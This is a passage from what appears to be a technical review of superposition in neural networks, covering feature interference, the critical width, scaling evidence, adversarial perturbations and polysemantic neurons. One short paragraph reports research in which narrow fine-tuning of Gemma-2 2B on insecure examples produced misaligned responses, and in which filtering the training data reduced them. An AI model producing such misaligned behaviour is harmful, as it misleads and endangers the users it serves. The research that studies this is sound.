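Other work supports the link between co-occurrence and the circle of months. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) mathematically derives circular word embeddings from co-occurrence statistics that stay almost the same when every month shifts by one place. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) constructs month embeddings from co-occurrence statistics in English Wikipedia. Circles can also have other causes. Prieto and colleagues found one in a network trained to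 add numbers modulo 113. Its inputs were uncorrelated, but it needed the sines and cosines of angles to do the addition.

The clearest evidence that interference helped came from comparing words in context with the same words alone. When "Beatles" was the only active word, the network almost completely failed to reconstruct it. In real samples, its R² was above 0.5, and context improved the reconstruction in 81% of the test samples that contained the word. The network's output for "Christmas" alone was only 0.2, when it should have been 1, and context again helped in 81% of samples. "December" was one of the words that raised the output for "Christmas".

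When the same context appears without the word, the network uses a negative bias and the ReLU to prevent a false reading. The bias also makes the network more likely to miss the word in an unusual context. Constructive interference and filtering can therefore both affect the same feature.

At width 800, with an R² cutoff of 0.5, a linear reader was enough for the 522 most frequent words in superposition, while another 4,073 needed a nonlinear reader. So most words in superposition still depended on filtering, even if context also helped some. Words with an R² below 0.3 also formed meaningful clusters. A network can place a rare medical term among other medical terms without storing enough to identify it, so a sensible arrangement of directions isn't evidence that the individual features are readable.

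Prieto and colleagues found similar clusters, and months arranged in a circle, in a small transformer trained to recall which words had already appeared. They don't have a general rule for when each mechanism dominates, and their main experiments train a network only to reconstruct words, not to compute anything from them.

### The square-root rule for related features

The rule that typical noise is √(k/d) counts each active feature as a separate random contribution. With correlations, the variance of the interference in the reading of feature i is

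Σⱼ Σₗ (wᵢ·wⱼ)(wᵢ·wₗ)·cov(xⱼ, xₗ)

where both sums run over all features except i, and cov is the covariance. For independent features only the terms with j = l remain, which gives the usual k/d. Otherwise the other terms can raise or lower the total. Even the correct variance doesn't show how much of the interference is useful, because that depends on its correlation with xᵢ.

Suppose 50 features are active at width 4096, and five of them are related to feature i and overlap its direction by 0.1 each, adding a total of 0.5 to the reading. The square-root rule predicts a contribution of about 0.035 from five features and 0.11 from all 50. If feature i is absent, the 0.5 is a false reading several times larger than the rule predicts. If feature i is active and its squared length is 0.5, the same contribution raises the reading to about 1 and is therefore signal, although it counts as noise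 under the rule.

The rule can also overestimate noise when contributions cancel. In the text experiment, mentioning all twelve months in a sample added almost nothing to the reading of "Christmas", because the months' overlaps with it had different signs. Longer samples contained more active words, which should have meant more noise, but a linear reader could reproduce a larger share of the network's output. The longer samples also had stronger shared patterns, so fewer principal components accounted for 95% of their variance.

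Ivanov and colleagues distinguish *incidental* interference, between unrelated features that share dimensions to save space, from *structural* interference, between features that are really related. Features for marine biology and abstract algebra might interfere incidentally, and those for the days of the week structurally. The square-root rule is still a reasonable benchmark for incidental interference, but it can be badly wrong for structural interference, even in a wide layer. Zhou (2026), in *Structural Instability of Feature Composition*, combined features from CLEVR, a dataset of images of simple shapes, and found that false activations began sooner than with random directions. Part of the paper's theory is heuristic, but the result is consistent with related features adding to the same reading.

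## How many features are worth keeping as width grows

In a layer with thousands of features, each feature's reading includes interference from so many others that the exact angle between any two directions hardly matters. The loss then depends on a few statistics of the directions, so we can calculate how many features a network should keep at each width, assuming the features are independent and equally important.

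### A solution that treats every feature alike

Cowsik and colleagues trained autoencoders on features that all fire with the same probability p and take values between 0 and 1 when active. Their networks had separate encoder and decoder matrices, so the product M of the two takes the place of WᵀW. As the number of features grew towards 8,192, the diagonal entries of M, which carry each feature's own signal, approached a common value a. The biases approached a common negative value b. The interference became close to Gaussian, with nearly the same variance for every feature. The output for a feature with value x is then

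x′ = ReLU(a(x + ν) + b)

where ν is the noise. In one network with 512 features and p = 4.5%, a was 1.29 and b was −0.18. Without noise, a value of 1 comes out as 1.11 and a value of 0.5 as 0.47, while anything below 0.14 comes out as 0.

The network can choose a and b freely, but the variance of ν is at least

(p/3 − p²/4)·(n/d − 1)

The first factor is the variance of one feature. The second is the Welch bound's minimum for the summed squared overlaps, averaged over features. For rare features in a crowded layer, the product is about k/(3d).

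Cowsik and colleagues built weights that reach this minimum from a Hadamard matrix, a square table of +1s and −1s whose rows are mutually orthogonal. Picking d of its n rows and dividing by √d gives n directions of length 1 that form a tight frame. They then tuned only a and b, and the loss matched that of trained networks. The paper's title comes from a plot of the overlaps, which looks like a woven rug, but the pattern doesn't affect the loss.

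How well this solution works depends on the ratio of the width d to k. If d is much smaller than k, the noise is much larger than the signal, the best a is close to zero, and the loss per feature is about p/3, the same as if the feature were dropped. If d is much larger than k, a bias of about √(2·ln(1/p)) times the noise blocks most false readings, and the loss per feature is at most of order (pk/d)·ln(1/p).

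A better activation function can't improve much on this. Even if we knew exactly which features were active, each reading would still contain noise, and the best possible estimate of an active feature's value would have a squared error of order k/d. Since a feature is active with probability p, any method that processes each reading separately has a loss per feature of at least order pk/d. This limit doesn't apply to sparse optimisation, because it uses all the readings together.

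### Narrow layers drop some of their features

The symmetric solution gives every feature the same length and bias at every width. Guo and colleagues found that trained networks do this only when they are wide enough. They trained the original toy model on 10,000 equally important features, with 50 active on average and active values drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. Doubling the range of values multiplies every loss by four but doesn't change which features are worth keeping.

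Every direction started at length 1. In narrow networks, training left one group of features with lengths of order 1 and shrank the rest almost to zero, although nothing in the data distinguished the two groups. In wide networks, all the lengths stayed in a single group. Guo and colleagues define the *critical width* as the smallest width at which there is only one group. The representation is partial below this width and full above it.

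They count the kept features with the formula

r = (Σ‖wᵢ‖²)² / Σ‖wᵢ‖⁴

If 6,000 directions have length 1 and the others have length 0, r is 6,000. As the width grew, r/n rose continuously until it reached 1. Even in the narrowest networks, r exceeded d. Training for longer didn't change the outcome, and ten runs with different random seeds gave almost identical values of r/n.

The loss curve alone isn't enough to identify the transition. Guo and colleagues also trained networks whose directions all had the same length, and networks with frozen random directions in which training adjusted only a shared length and a shared bias. Neither kind can drop individual features, yet their loss curves had the same trend and a similar bend. In the full-representation range, the equal-length networks had nearly the same loss as the unrestricted ones.

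### The loss with r features kept

To predict r, Guo and colleagues assume that r features have vectors of equal length and the same bias, while the other n − r have zero vectors. In the formulas below, m₁, m₂ and v are the mean, mean square and variance of a feature's value when it is active. If active values are uniform between 0 and 2, then m₁ = 1, m₂ = 4/3 and v = 1/3.

1. A dropped feature costs its variance, D = p·m₂ − p²·m₁². With p = 0.005 this is about 0.0066.
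2. On average, rp of the kept features are active. The earlier formula for Gaussian interference then gives each reading a noise variance of σ² = rp·m₂·(r−d)/(d(r−1)), which is close to rp·m₂/d when r is much larger than d.
3. A bias of −βσ lets through only a small fraction F(β) of the squared noise on absent features, as in the earlier table of biases.
4. The bias also lowers every active value by βσ. Longer directions compensate, but they raise strong values more than weak ones, so a single scale can't restore all of them. The best scale leaves a fraction v/m₂ of the squared shift, which is one quarter here. With yes-or-no features, v is zero and the scale can restore the value completely.

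Adding up these errors gives the loss of one kept feature when the noise is small:

L = σ²·[F(β) + p(β²v/m₂ + 1)]

Raising β reduces false readings but distorts active values more. At p = 0.005 the best β is about 2.4, which gives a bracket of 0.0139. False readings make up 13% of it, distortion from the bias 51%, and noise on active values 36%. Most of the remaining error is therefore in the values of active features, as Cowsik and colleagues also observed.

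As features become rarer, the best β approaches √(2·ln(n/k)) and the distortion term dominates. Substituting σ² and p = k/n gives

L ≈ 2v·k²·r·ln(n/k)/(n²d)

At p = 0.005 this is within 5% of the fuller expression, partly because the terms it omits offset its overestimate of β.

The final step is to choose the r that minimizes the total loss, rL + (n−r)D. Since L is proportional to r, the first term grows as r², while the benefit of keeping features grows only as r.

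### The cost of the last feature

Suppose a network already keeps r features and adds one more. The new feature is read with error L. It also raises the noise variance in every other reading by a fraction 1/r, which adds L/r to the error of each of the r existing features, or L in total. Together these errors come to 2L, so adding the feature is worthwhile only if 2L is less than D.

For the last of the n features, cost and benefit are equal at the width

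d* = (4v/m₂)·k·ln(n/k)

With values uniform between 0 and 2, the factor 4v/m₂ is exactly 1, so d* is 50·ln(200), or about 265. The next table uses the approximate formula for the last of the 10,000 features, with D rounded to p·m₂. Its final two columns show the best number of features to keep and the resulting loss as a share of the loss from storing nothing.

| Width d | Error in own reading | Error added to others | Benefit | Best r | Loss |
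|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0088 | 0.0088 | 0.0067 | 3,780 | 81% |
| 132 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 | 4,980 | 75% |
| 200 | 0.0044 | 0.0044 | 0.0067 | 7,550 | 62% |
| 265 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 | 0.0067 | 10,000 | 50% |
| 530 | 0.0017 | 0.0017 | 0.0067 | 10,000 | 25% |

At width 132, if the network keeps every feature, each one has the same error as a dropped feature, so keeping everything is no better than keeping nothing. Keeping half the features gives 25% less total error than either, because the dropped half has the same error as before while the kept half has half the noise. A network can therefore do best by keeping some features and dropping others, even when the features are identical.

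The asymptotic estimate of 265 is too low. Guo and colleagues place their trained networks in the full-representation range at widths of 350 and above. The derivation assumes that the noise is small compared with the signal, but at width 265 the typical noise is 0.5 and the average active value is only 1. A bias large enough to block that noise needs a large rescaling, which amplifies the noise on active features. The formula leaves out this amplification. Minimising the Gaussian loss numerically, without the small-noise assumption, puts the transition at roughly 335.

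At this width, the network recovers mainly the strong activations of the features it keeps. In the numerical solution, the best threshold is around 1.1, so the output is usually zero when a feature's value is in the lower half of its range. The strong activations account for most of the squared error that the network can remove.

The asymptotic formula also gets one trend wrong. It predicts that the critical width shrinks as active values become more alike, reaching zero for yes-or-no features. In trained networks with 16 active features on average, the critical width grew instead. The full numerical version of the approximation predicts this growth, so the error comes from the asymptotic simplification.

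### Loss on either side of the critical width

If d is far below d*, the network drops most features, and the total squared error per input is close to k·m₂, or 67 in the example. The error is proportional to k because each additional active feature is probably one that the network has dropped. By the asymptotic formula, the remaining share of the loss is 1 − d/(2d*), so going from width 20 to width 40 reduces it only from 96% to 92%.

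Above d*, all features are present and the total squared error per input is about

2v·k²·ln(n/k)/d

Doubling the width now halves the loss. Doubling k nearly quadruples it, since there are twice as many active features and each has twice the noise variance. At width 1,000, going from 50 to 100 active features raises the predicted total from 8.8 to 30.7, a factor of 3.5 rather than 4 because the logarithm falls a little. The losses of trained networks followed both patterns, growing about linearly with k in narrow networks and about quadratically in wide ones.

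At d*, the two formulas have the same slope and give the same loss, which is half the loss from storing nothing. The predicted curve therefore bends at the transition without a jump or a corner. The change is smoother than in the two-feature diagrams because there are thousands of features and the network can add them one at a time.

Guo and colleagues also mapped r/n over a range of widths and numbers of active features. When they divided each width by k·ln(n/k), the transitions lined up. The formula makes a stronger prediction, that below d* the ratio of kept features to dimensions is constant at n/(k·ln(n/k)), or about 38 in the example. At the sizes they could test, the measured ratio varied with width and peaked near the transition. The constant ratio requires ln(n/k) to be much larger than 1, but in the example it is only ln(200), or about 5.3.

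### Uneven frequencies

Uneven frequencies raise the width needed to keep every feature, even if the average number of active features stays the same, because a narrow layer drops the rarest features first. A rare feature brings less benefit and adds less noise to other readings, both in proportion to how often it fires. But false readings of the feature itself don't fall in proportion, because they occur when it is absent, which is almost always. A stronger bias would block more of them but would also distort the feature more when it fires. The rarest feature therefore brings the least benefit relative to the error it causes, and it determines when the representation becomes full.

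The loss still falls. In narrow layers, this is because the dropped features seldom occur. For wide layers, the formula above predicts no change because it depends only on the average firing probability. Guo and colleagues find the missing effect by starting from the best arrangement for equal frequencies. If the network kept that arrangement, making some features more common and others less common by the same amount would leave the total loss unchanged, because each feature's loss is linear in its own firing probability. The network can then reduce the loss by giving common features more width and weaker biases. For small differences in frequency, the loss falls in proportion to the sum of the squared differences from the average.

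Feature frequencies matter more when the layer drops features. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, controlled whether it did so in the same toy model. Ordinary weight decay shrank many feature directions to zero, while a reversed version pushed every direction's length towards 1. With many features missing, the loss was close to m₂ times the total firing probability of the missing features, so it depended on how quickly frequencies declined. If the i-th most common feature fires in proportion to i^(−1.5) and the network keeps only the d most common of a much larger number, doubling the width cuts the loss by only 29%. With all the features present, doubling the width roughly halved the loss for a wide range of frequency distributions. Guo and colleagues used no weight decay, and their networks moved from one behaviour to the other as the width increased.

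### Why the scale matches compressed sensing

The critical width has the same form, k·log(n/k), as the number of measurements that compressed sensing needs to recover k active features out of n. The toy model doesn't carry out sparse optimisation, so it isn't obvious why the two have the same form.

The logarithm in the toy model comes from the bias. Absent features outnumber active ones by about n/k to 1, so the bias has to be about √(2·ln(n/k)) times the noise before false readings stop dominating the loss. It also has to stay below the typical value of an active feature, or the reader will erase the signal too. If that value is 1 and the noise is √(k/d), both conditions hold only when

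d > 2k·ln(n/k)

The same two conditions apply to the threshold readers of Ivanitskiy and colleagues. Guo and colleagues therefore suggest that the critical width, below which one thresholding step can no longer recover a layer's features, is also the width below which representing all of them stops being worthwhile.

The widths agree only in how they scale. For 10,000 features with 50 active, the limit given earlier for exact recovery by sparse optimisation is about 530 dimensions. The formula of Li and colleagues for reading yes-or-no features with the best threshold and no errors gives about 2,500. The toy model keeps every feature once the width reaches about 350, though its loss is still around half of what it would be with nothing stored. A feature can be worth keeping at widths much too small for it to be read reliably, because any reading that is better than none lowers the squared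 error.

### How far the result extends

Guo and colleagues tested one kind of dependence between features. Every pair of features is equally likely to fire together, but the number of active features varies more between inputs than it would if features were independent. With an average of 20 active features, this raised the critical width. It also raised the loss of wide networks, because the extra noise that gets past the bias on inputs with many active features outweighs the reduction on inputs with few. Narrow networks were hardly affected. Stronger dependence could have the opposite effect. If all features always fired together, one direction would be enough to record whether they were present. The analysis doesn't cover the related groups of features described in the previous section.

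The Gaussian assumption makes the predicted loss slightly too high because it misses an adjustment that training makes. In the equal-length networks, the variance of the interference was already at the Welch bound, so training could improve only the shape of its distribution. Training made large positive values, which get past the bias, rarer than in a Gaussian distribution with the same variance. When Guo and colleagues used the measured distribution instead, their formula matched the trained loss. The distribution's asymmetry fades as d/n approaches zero, so the Gaussian formula should be most accurate for very crowded layers.

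The choice of squared error may matter more. Squared error lets a network give up on some features completely if that improves the average, while a higher power penalises one large error more than several small ones. In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a network with 50 hidden neurons to output the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, of which two were active on average. With squared error, the network learned half of the outputs perfectly and ignored the rest. With each of the higher powers they tried, from 2.5 to 8, it learned all 100 about equally well.

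The toy model's formula implies that 50 dimensions should have been more than enough, since k·ln(n/k) is only about 8 here. But this network applies its ReLU in the hidden layer, has no bias, and computes its outputs as linear functions of the hidden neurons' activations. It has no output threshold to remove false readings, so adding a feature affects the loss differently. The critical width therefore depends on the readout and the loss as well as on the number of active features.

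## Evidence from trained language and vision models

In the toy models, the loss falls as 1/d once a layer is wide enough to represent all its features, and narrower layers drop some of them. This is hard to test in a trained model because nobody knows its features in advance. Some researchers therefore study the output layer and treat the model's tokens or classes as the features. Others estimate the features of a hidden layer, usually with a sparse autoencoder.

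### Loss and width in language models

A language model scores each possible next token by taking the inner product of its final vector with that token's row in an output matrix. If tokens count as features, the rows are feature directions and n is the size of the vocabulary, usually more than 50,000. Liu and colleagues examined this matrix in four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Every row had a nonzero length, so they concluded that the models represent every token. The mean squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/d, but the data were noisy and the researchers didn't fit a line to them.

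They then measured each model's loss on four collections of text and fitted

L = C/d^α + L₀

with the same C and α for all models. L₀ stands for the loss that extra width can't remove, such as the uncertainty of language itself, and it has a separate value for each combination of family and text collection. The best fit was α = 0.91 ± 0.04, so doubling the width removes about 47% of the loss that depends on width. The toy model's exponent of 1 would remove 50%. From published results on DeepMind's Chinchilla models, they inferred a similar exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

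The measurements of the output matrix are weak evidence by themselves. Random directions also have a mean squared overlap of 1/d, so the overlaps don't show that training found a good arrangement. A nonzero row also doesn't show that the model represents a token well. Liu and colleagues suggest that the loss may favour giving even an unimportant token a nonzero row that overlaps negatively with other rows, because this lowers the token's score when the token is wrong.

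Greater depth could also explain the loss curve. The wider models in these families usually have more layers too, and their parameter counts grow roughly as d^2.5. Liu and colleagues accept that the layers' computations contribute to the loss. They argue that if designers balance width and depth well, the contributions from width and depth should shrink at a similar rate, which would also give an exponent near 1. In that case, the fit can't show how much of the improvement comes from smaller overlaps.

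### Narrow students of a wider teacher

In *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) varied the width of models trained by distillation, in which a "student" model learns to reproduce the predictions of a "teacher". Their teacher was Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers and a width of 1,024. They trained five students at widths from 128 to 1,024, keeping the depth fixed at 24 layers.

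They first estimated the teacher's features with sparse autoencoders. At layer 12, they counted 28,665 *latents* (n), the features that an autoencoder learns, of which 218 (k) were active on average. Their critical width is 1,065, from the formula k·ln(n/k), which has the same form as in the toy model. They assume that a narrower layer keeps only the most important features, about 27 per dimension, and that dropping the others sets a minimum for the student's loss. The calculated minimum is in units of squared activation, so they multiplied it by a fitted constant, 8.97, to compare it with the measured loss. The losses below are in nats per token and measure how far the student's predicted probabilities are from the teacher's.

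| Width | Parameters | Features kept, by the formula | Measured loss | Excess over the full-width student | Predicted excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 18 million | 3,446 | 1.320 | 0.734 | 0.713 |
| 256 | 45 million | 6,892 | 1.008 | 0.422 | 0.359 |
| 512 | 127 million | 13,784 | 0.733 | 0.147 | 0.100 |
| 768 | 247 million | 20,676 | 0.652 | 0.066 | 0.014 |
| 1,024 | 405 million | 27,568 | 0.586 | 0 | 0.001 |

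The predicted order of the losses is right, but almost any theory would predict that order because the narrower students also have far fewer parameters. The predicted loss is good at width 128 and too low by a factor of almost five at width 768. A power law that uses no information about features, 11.6·d^(−0.47) + 0.13, fits the five losses slightly better, though it has one more free constant.

The formula predicts almost no loss for the full-width student, but its loss is 0.586. Sarkar and Deka attribute this to a baseline that doesn't depend on width. Unfinished training could also contribute, because another 10,000 steps lowered the narrowest student's loss by 2.8%. The formula also predicts that the teacher can hold about 1,100 fewer features than the autoencoder found in it, so the feature count or the formula's constant must be slightly wrong.

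To find out what the students had lost, Sarkar and Deka trained linear classifiers to detect six properties of a text, such as whether it was in French or about sports. At width 128, accuracy differed from the teacher's by only 1.3 percentage points on average, although the formula predicts that this student drops 88% of the features. They conclude that the loss comes from thousands of fine-grained features, each of which matters little. This is plausible, but they didn't test whether individual features disappear at the predicted widths. Without that test, it's hard to tell whether the loss comes from dropped features or from a general shortage of parameters.

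### Estimating the features

The distillation test took its values for n, k and importance from an autoencoder. The researcher chooses the number of latents, which limits n. According to Shi and colleagues, the latents of one autoencoder can split into the latents of another with a different size, so no single size gives the true number of features.

The number of active features, k, depends on how strongly the autoencoder penalises activity. For layer 8 of Pythia-410M, Sarkar and Deka's paper gives about 7,400 active latents in its account of training but 235 in its table of measurements. The critical width would be about 10,600 with the first figure and is 1,147 with the second.

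Importance is the hardest of the three to estimate. Sarkar and Deka used the average squared activation of each latent, which combines how often it fires with how large its values are. This average doesn't measure how much the model's loss would rise without the feature. A rare feature that determines the next token could score lower than a common one that has no effect on the output.

An autoencoder can also reconstruct a layer's vectors fairly well without finding the right features. Shi and colleagues report a test on artificial data in which an autoencoder explained 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 true directions. With different data and a different matching rule, recovery was almost complete. On a model trained on chess, autoencoders scored 0.48 for coverage of known board properties, whereas linear probes trained for those properties scored 0.98.

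Autoencoders describe every vector as a sparse sum of fixed directions, so using them as a test also means assuming much of what is being tested. A more direct test would count how many features from a known list can be recovered from one layer to a given accuracy, then compare that count with the layer's width. Shi and colleagues found no such measurement for a trained network.

### The effective number of features

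Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, reduced the autoencoder's output to a single number. If sᵢ is latent i's share of all activation over a sample of inputs, the effective number of features is

F = exp(−Σ sᵢ ln sᵢ)

Four latents with equal shares give F = 4. If one latent has 97% of the activation and the other three have 1% each, F is 1.2. Bereska and colleagues say that a layer is in superposition when F exceeds the layer's width.

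In 100 toy models with 20 features and five dimensions, estimates from autoencoders had a correlation of 0.94 with the same measure calculated from the models' weights. In one early layer of Pythia-70M, about 21,000 latents were active. The effective number of features in this layer is 5,600 (about 11 per dimension) in the paper's text but 10,000 (about 20 per dimension) in a figure.

F doesn't measure overlap, however. Four features with 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% of the activation need four orthogonal directions to avoid interference, even though F is 1.2. F can also rise because activation is spread more evenly over the same features. In a small test network, F kept growing with the size of the autoencoder when the penalty on activity was weak. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend using F to compare networks under identical settings, not as a literal count of features.

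One of their comparisons supports the role of sparsity. They trained small transformers to reverse or sort sequences and forced the features into progressively fewer dimensions. The effective number of features never rose meaningfully above the width, and performance declined and eventually collapsed once the width fell below about 12 for reversing or 10 for sorting. They attribute this to the tasks using most features on every input, so that sharing dimensions would cause too much interference. They didn't directly measure how often the features fire.

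### Perturbations that exploit interference

Most interference cancels out on ordinary inputs, but a deliberately perturbed input can make many small overlaps add up in one direction. Shi and colleagues recount that vulnerability to such perturbations more than tripled in the 2022 toy models as superposition formed.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) tested this in classifiers, with the classes as features. Their simplest networks receive evidence for each of n classes, pass it through d dimensions and output the class with the most evidence. In theory, the most effective small perturbation changes each input in proportion to the overlap between its class's direction and the difference between the directions of the two competing classes. Perturbations found by automated search closely matched this prediction,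 with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions.

When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, the directions became orthogonal and all 1,000 attempts failed. The arrangement of the directions also determined whether a perturbation made for one network worked on another. Networks trained on uncorrelated inputs had different arrangements, and only 5% of perturbations transferred between them. When correlations in the inputs forced nearly the same arrangement on every network, 98% transferred.

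Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on standard image collections, with a narrow layer just before the class scores. They measured how a perturbation changed the scores of classes other than the original and the new one, and compared these changes with the ones that the overlaps predicted. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the results were:

| Width of the narrow layer | Average size of overlap | Correlation with the prediction | Accuracy on normal images |
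|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 58.7% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 79.0% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.3% |

Geometry explains part of this trend. In two dimensions, two numbers determine how all ten scores change, so even an arbitrary perturbation that favours the new class over the old one will tend to fit the prediction. If the class directions are evenly spread, a random perturbation of this kind would give a correlation of roughly 0.6 in two dimensions and 0.26 in ten. The measured 0.89 is well above 0.6, so the overlaps do appear to shape the perturbations, but the mechanism weakens less than the fall from 0.89 to 0.16 suggests.

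Removing most of the overlap between features didn't protect the image classifiers. Shi and colleagues note that the classifiers' robustness to perturbations stayed low and roughly flat as the narrow layer changed width. Other weaknesses must therefore be enough to mislead the classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but not that it is necessary.

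Interference may also affect what language models learn. Fine-tuning on a narrow task can cause harmful behaviour elsewhere. Minegishi and others, whose work Shi and colleagues describe, attribute this to overlap between features, arguing that strengthening one feature also strengthens those with similar directions. They ranked a mixture of secure and insecure training examples for Gemma-2 2B by closeness to toxic features. Removing the closest half reduced misaligned responses from 87 to 57, a larger reduction than from removing the same number of examples at random. Filtering by a language model's judgement worked about as well. The overlaps might reflect related meanings, in which case they aren't a side effect of limited width.

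### Training against perturbations

If perturbations exploit interference, including them in training should increase the loss from overlap and leave fewer features worth representing. As expected, toy models with 100 features in 20 dimensions dropped more features when trained on a mixture of normal and perturbed inputs than when trained only on normal ones (Elimadi 2026, *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*).

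In a second experiment, Elimadi multiplied the values of 30 features by 6 and those of the other 70 by 0.2. The 70 scaled-down features stood for "non-robust" features, which help on normal inputs but which perturbations easily destroy. Training on perturbed inputs made the network drop exactly those 70 features at each of the four sparsity levels tested. Normal training kept all 100 features at the two sparsest levels.

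The experiment's design made this result likely. A small feature contributes only 1/900 as much squared error as a large one with the same firing probability, so its feature benefit is tiny. The perturbations were about a tenth as long as an average input, several times larger than any value a small feature could have. The experiment shows how perturbations can make interference outweigh the benefit of representing weak features, but a real network's non-robust features may not be weak in this way.

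Bereska and colleagues found that training image classifiers against perturbations had varying effects on the effective number of features. The number rose by up to a factor of two on tasks with two classes, but fell by up to 60% with ten classes. Narrow networks tended to lose features and wide ones to gain them. In a ResNet-18, a standard image network, the number fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the later ones.

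One proposed explanation is that a network with spare capacity adds features that help it resist perturbations, while one without spare capacity has to drop some. But F, the estimated number of features, also rises when activation is spread more evenly, so the increase in F might not mean more features. Some results don't fit either explanation, such as cases in which mild perturbations raised F and stronger ones lowered it below its starting value.

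### Shared neurons that arise by chance

Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features, can appear even when a network has at least as many neurons as features. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and others on how this happens. The random starting weights can favour the same neuron for several features, and training with noise or a penalty that encourages sparse activity can preserve the arrangement. If 1,000 features were each assigned to one of 1,000 neurons at random, about a quarter of the neurons would have two or more features. With 10,000 neurons, about 50 pairs of features would still share a neuron.

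A shared neuron therefore doesn't show that the feature benefit outweighed the interference, or that the layer was short of dimensions. Nobody has measured what fraction of a language model's shared neurons arise by chance. Changes with model size are also hard to interpret. According to Shi and colleagues, switching off one neuron that responds to a particular context raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters and by 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. The larger model might spread the feature over more neurons, or it might have other ways to compute the same thing.

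### Features that don't fit a single direction

Language models represent some concepts in several dimensions and some quantities along curves. An autoencoder trained to find single directions may split such a concept into many latents. For example, 36 latents could cover a circle in steps of 10 degrees, with neighbouring directions overlapping by 0.98. Counting the latents would give 36 features in two dimensions, although the model stores only one quantity. The overlaps would be part of how the model represents that quantity, so the square-root rule for noise wouldn't apply.

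Shi and colleagues cite similar findings in image models, where groups of dimensions described some concepts better than single directions did. They also cite a study of a transformer that forecasts time series. Using a larger autoencoder on its activations changed performance by only 0.214% on average, and the study concluded that superposition was unnecessary for the model. That evidence comes from one layer of one model, and an autoencoder's failure to find more features doesn't prove that they are absent.

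### Predictions tested only in toy models

The critical width remains untested in trained models. Sarkar and Deka calculated one, but their student models' losses don't show a transition there, and they didn't track which features disappeared. Output matrices are also unlikely to show the transition. If k = 50 tokens out of n = 50,000 count as active at once, k·ln(n/k) is only about 345, which is below even Pythia-70M's width of 512.

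The toy models also predict how strongly biases should filter noise. Gurnee and colleagues found negative biases in neurons in early language-model layers, which is compatible with this prediction, but they didn't compare the biases with the interference those neurons receive.

The prediction that features get unequal shares of the width may be the easiest to test, because researchers can count how often each token occurs. Liu and colleagues found that token frequencies fall roughly in proportion to 1/rank, but they averaged the overlaps over the whole vocabulary instead of comparing common tokens with rare ones. Frequent features had longer directions than rare ones in Liu and colleagues' toy networks, but slightly shorter ones in the solution that Guo and colleagues calculated for a toy model with nearly equal frequencies.
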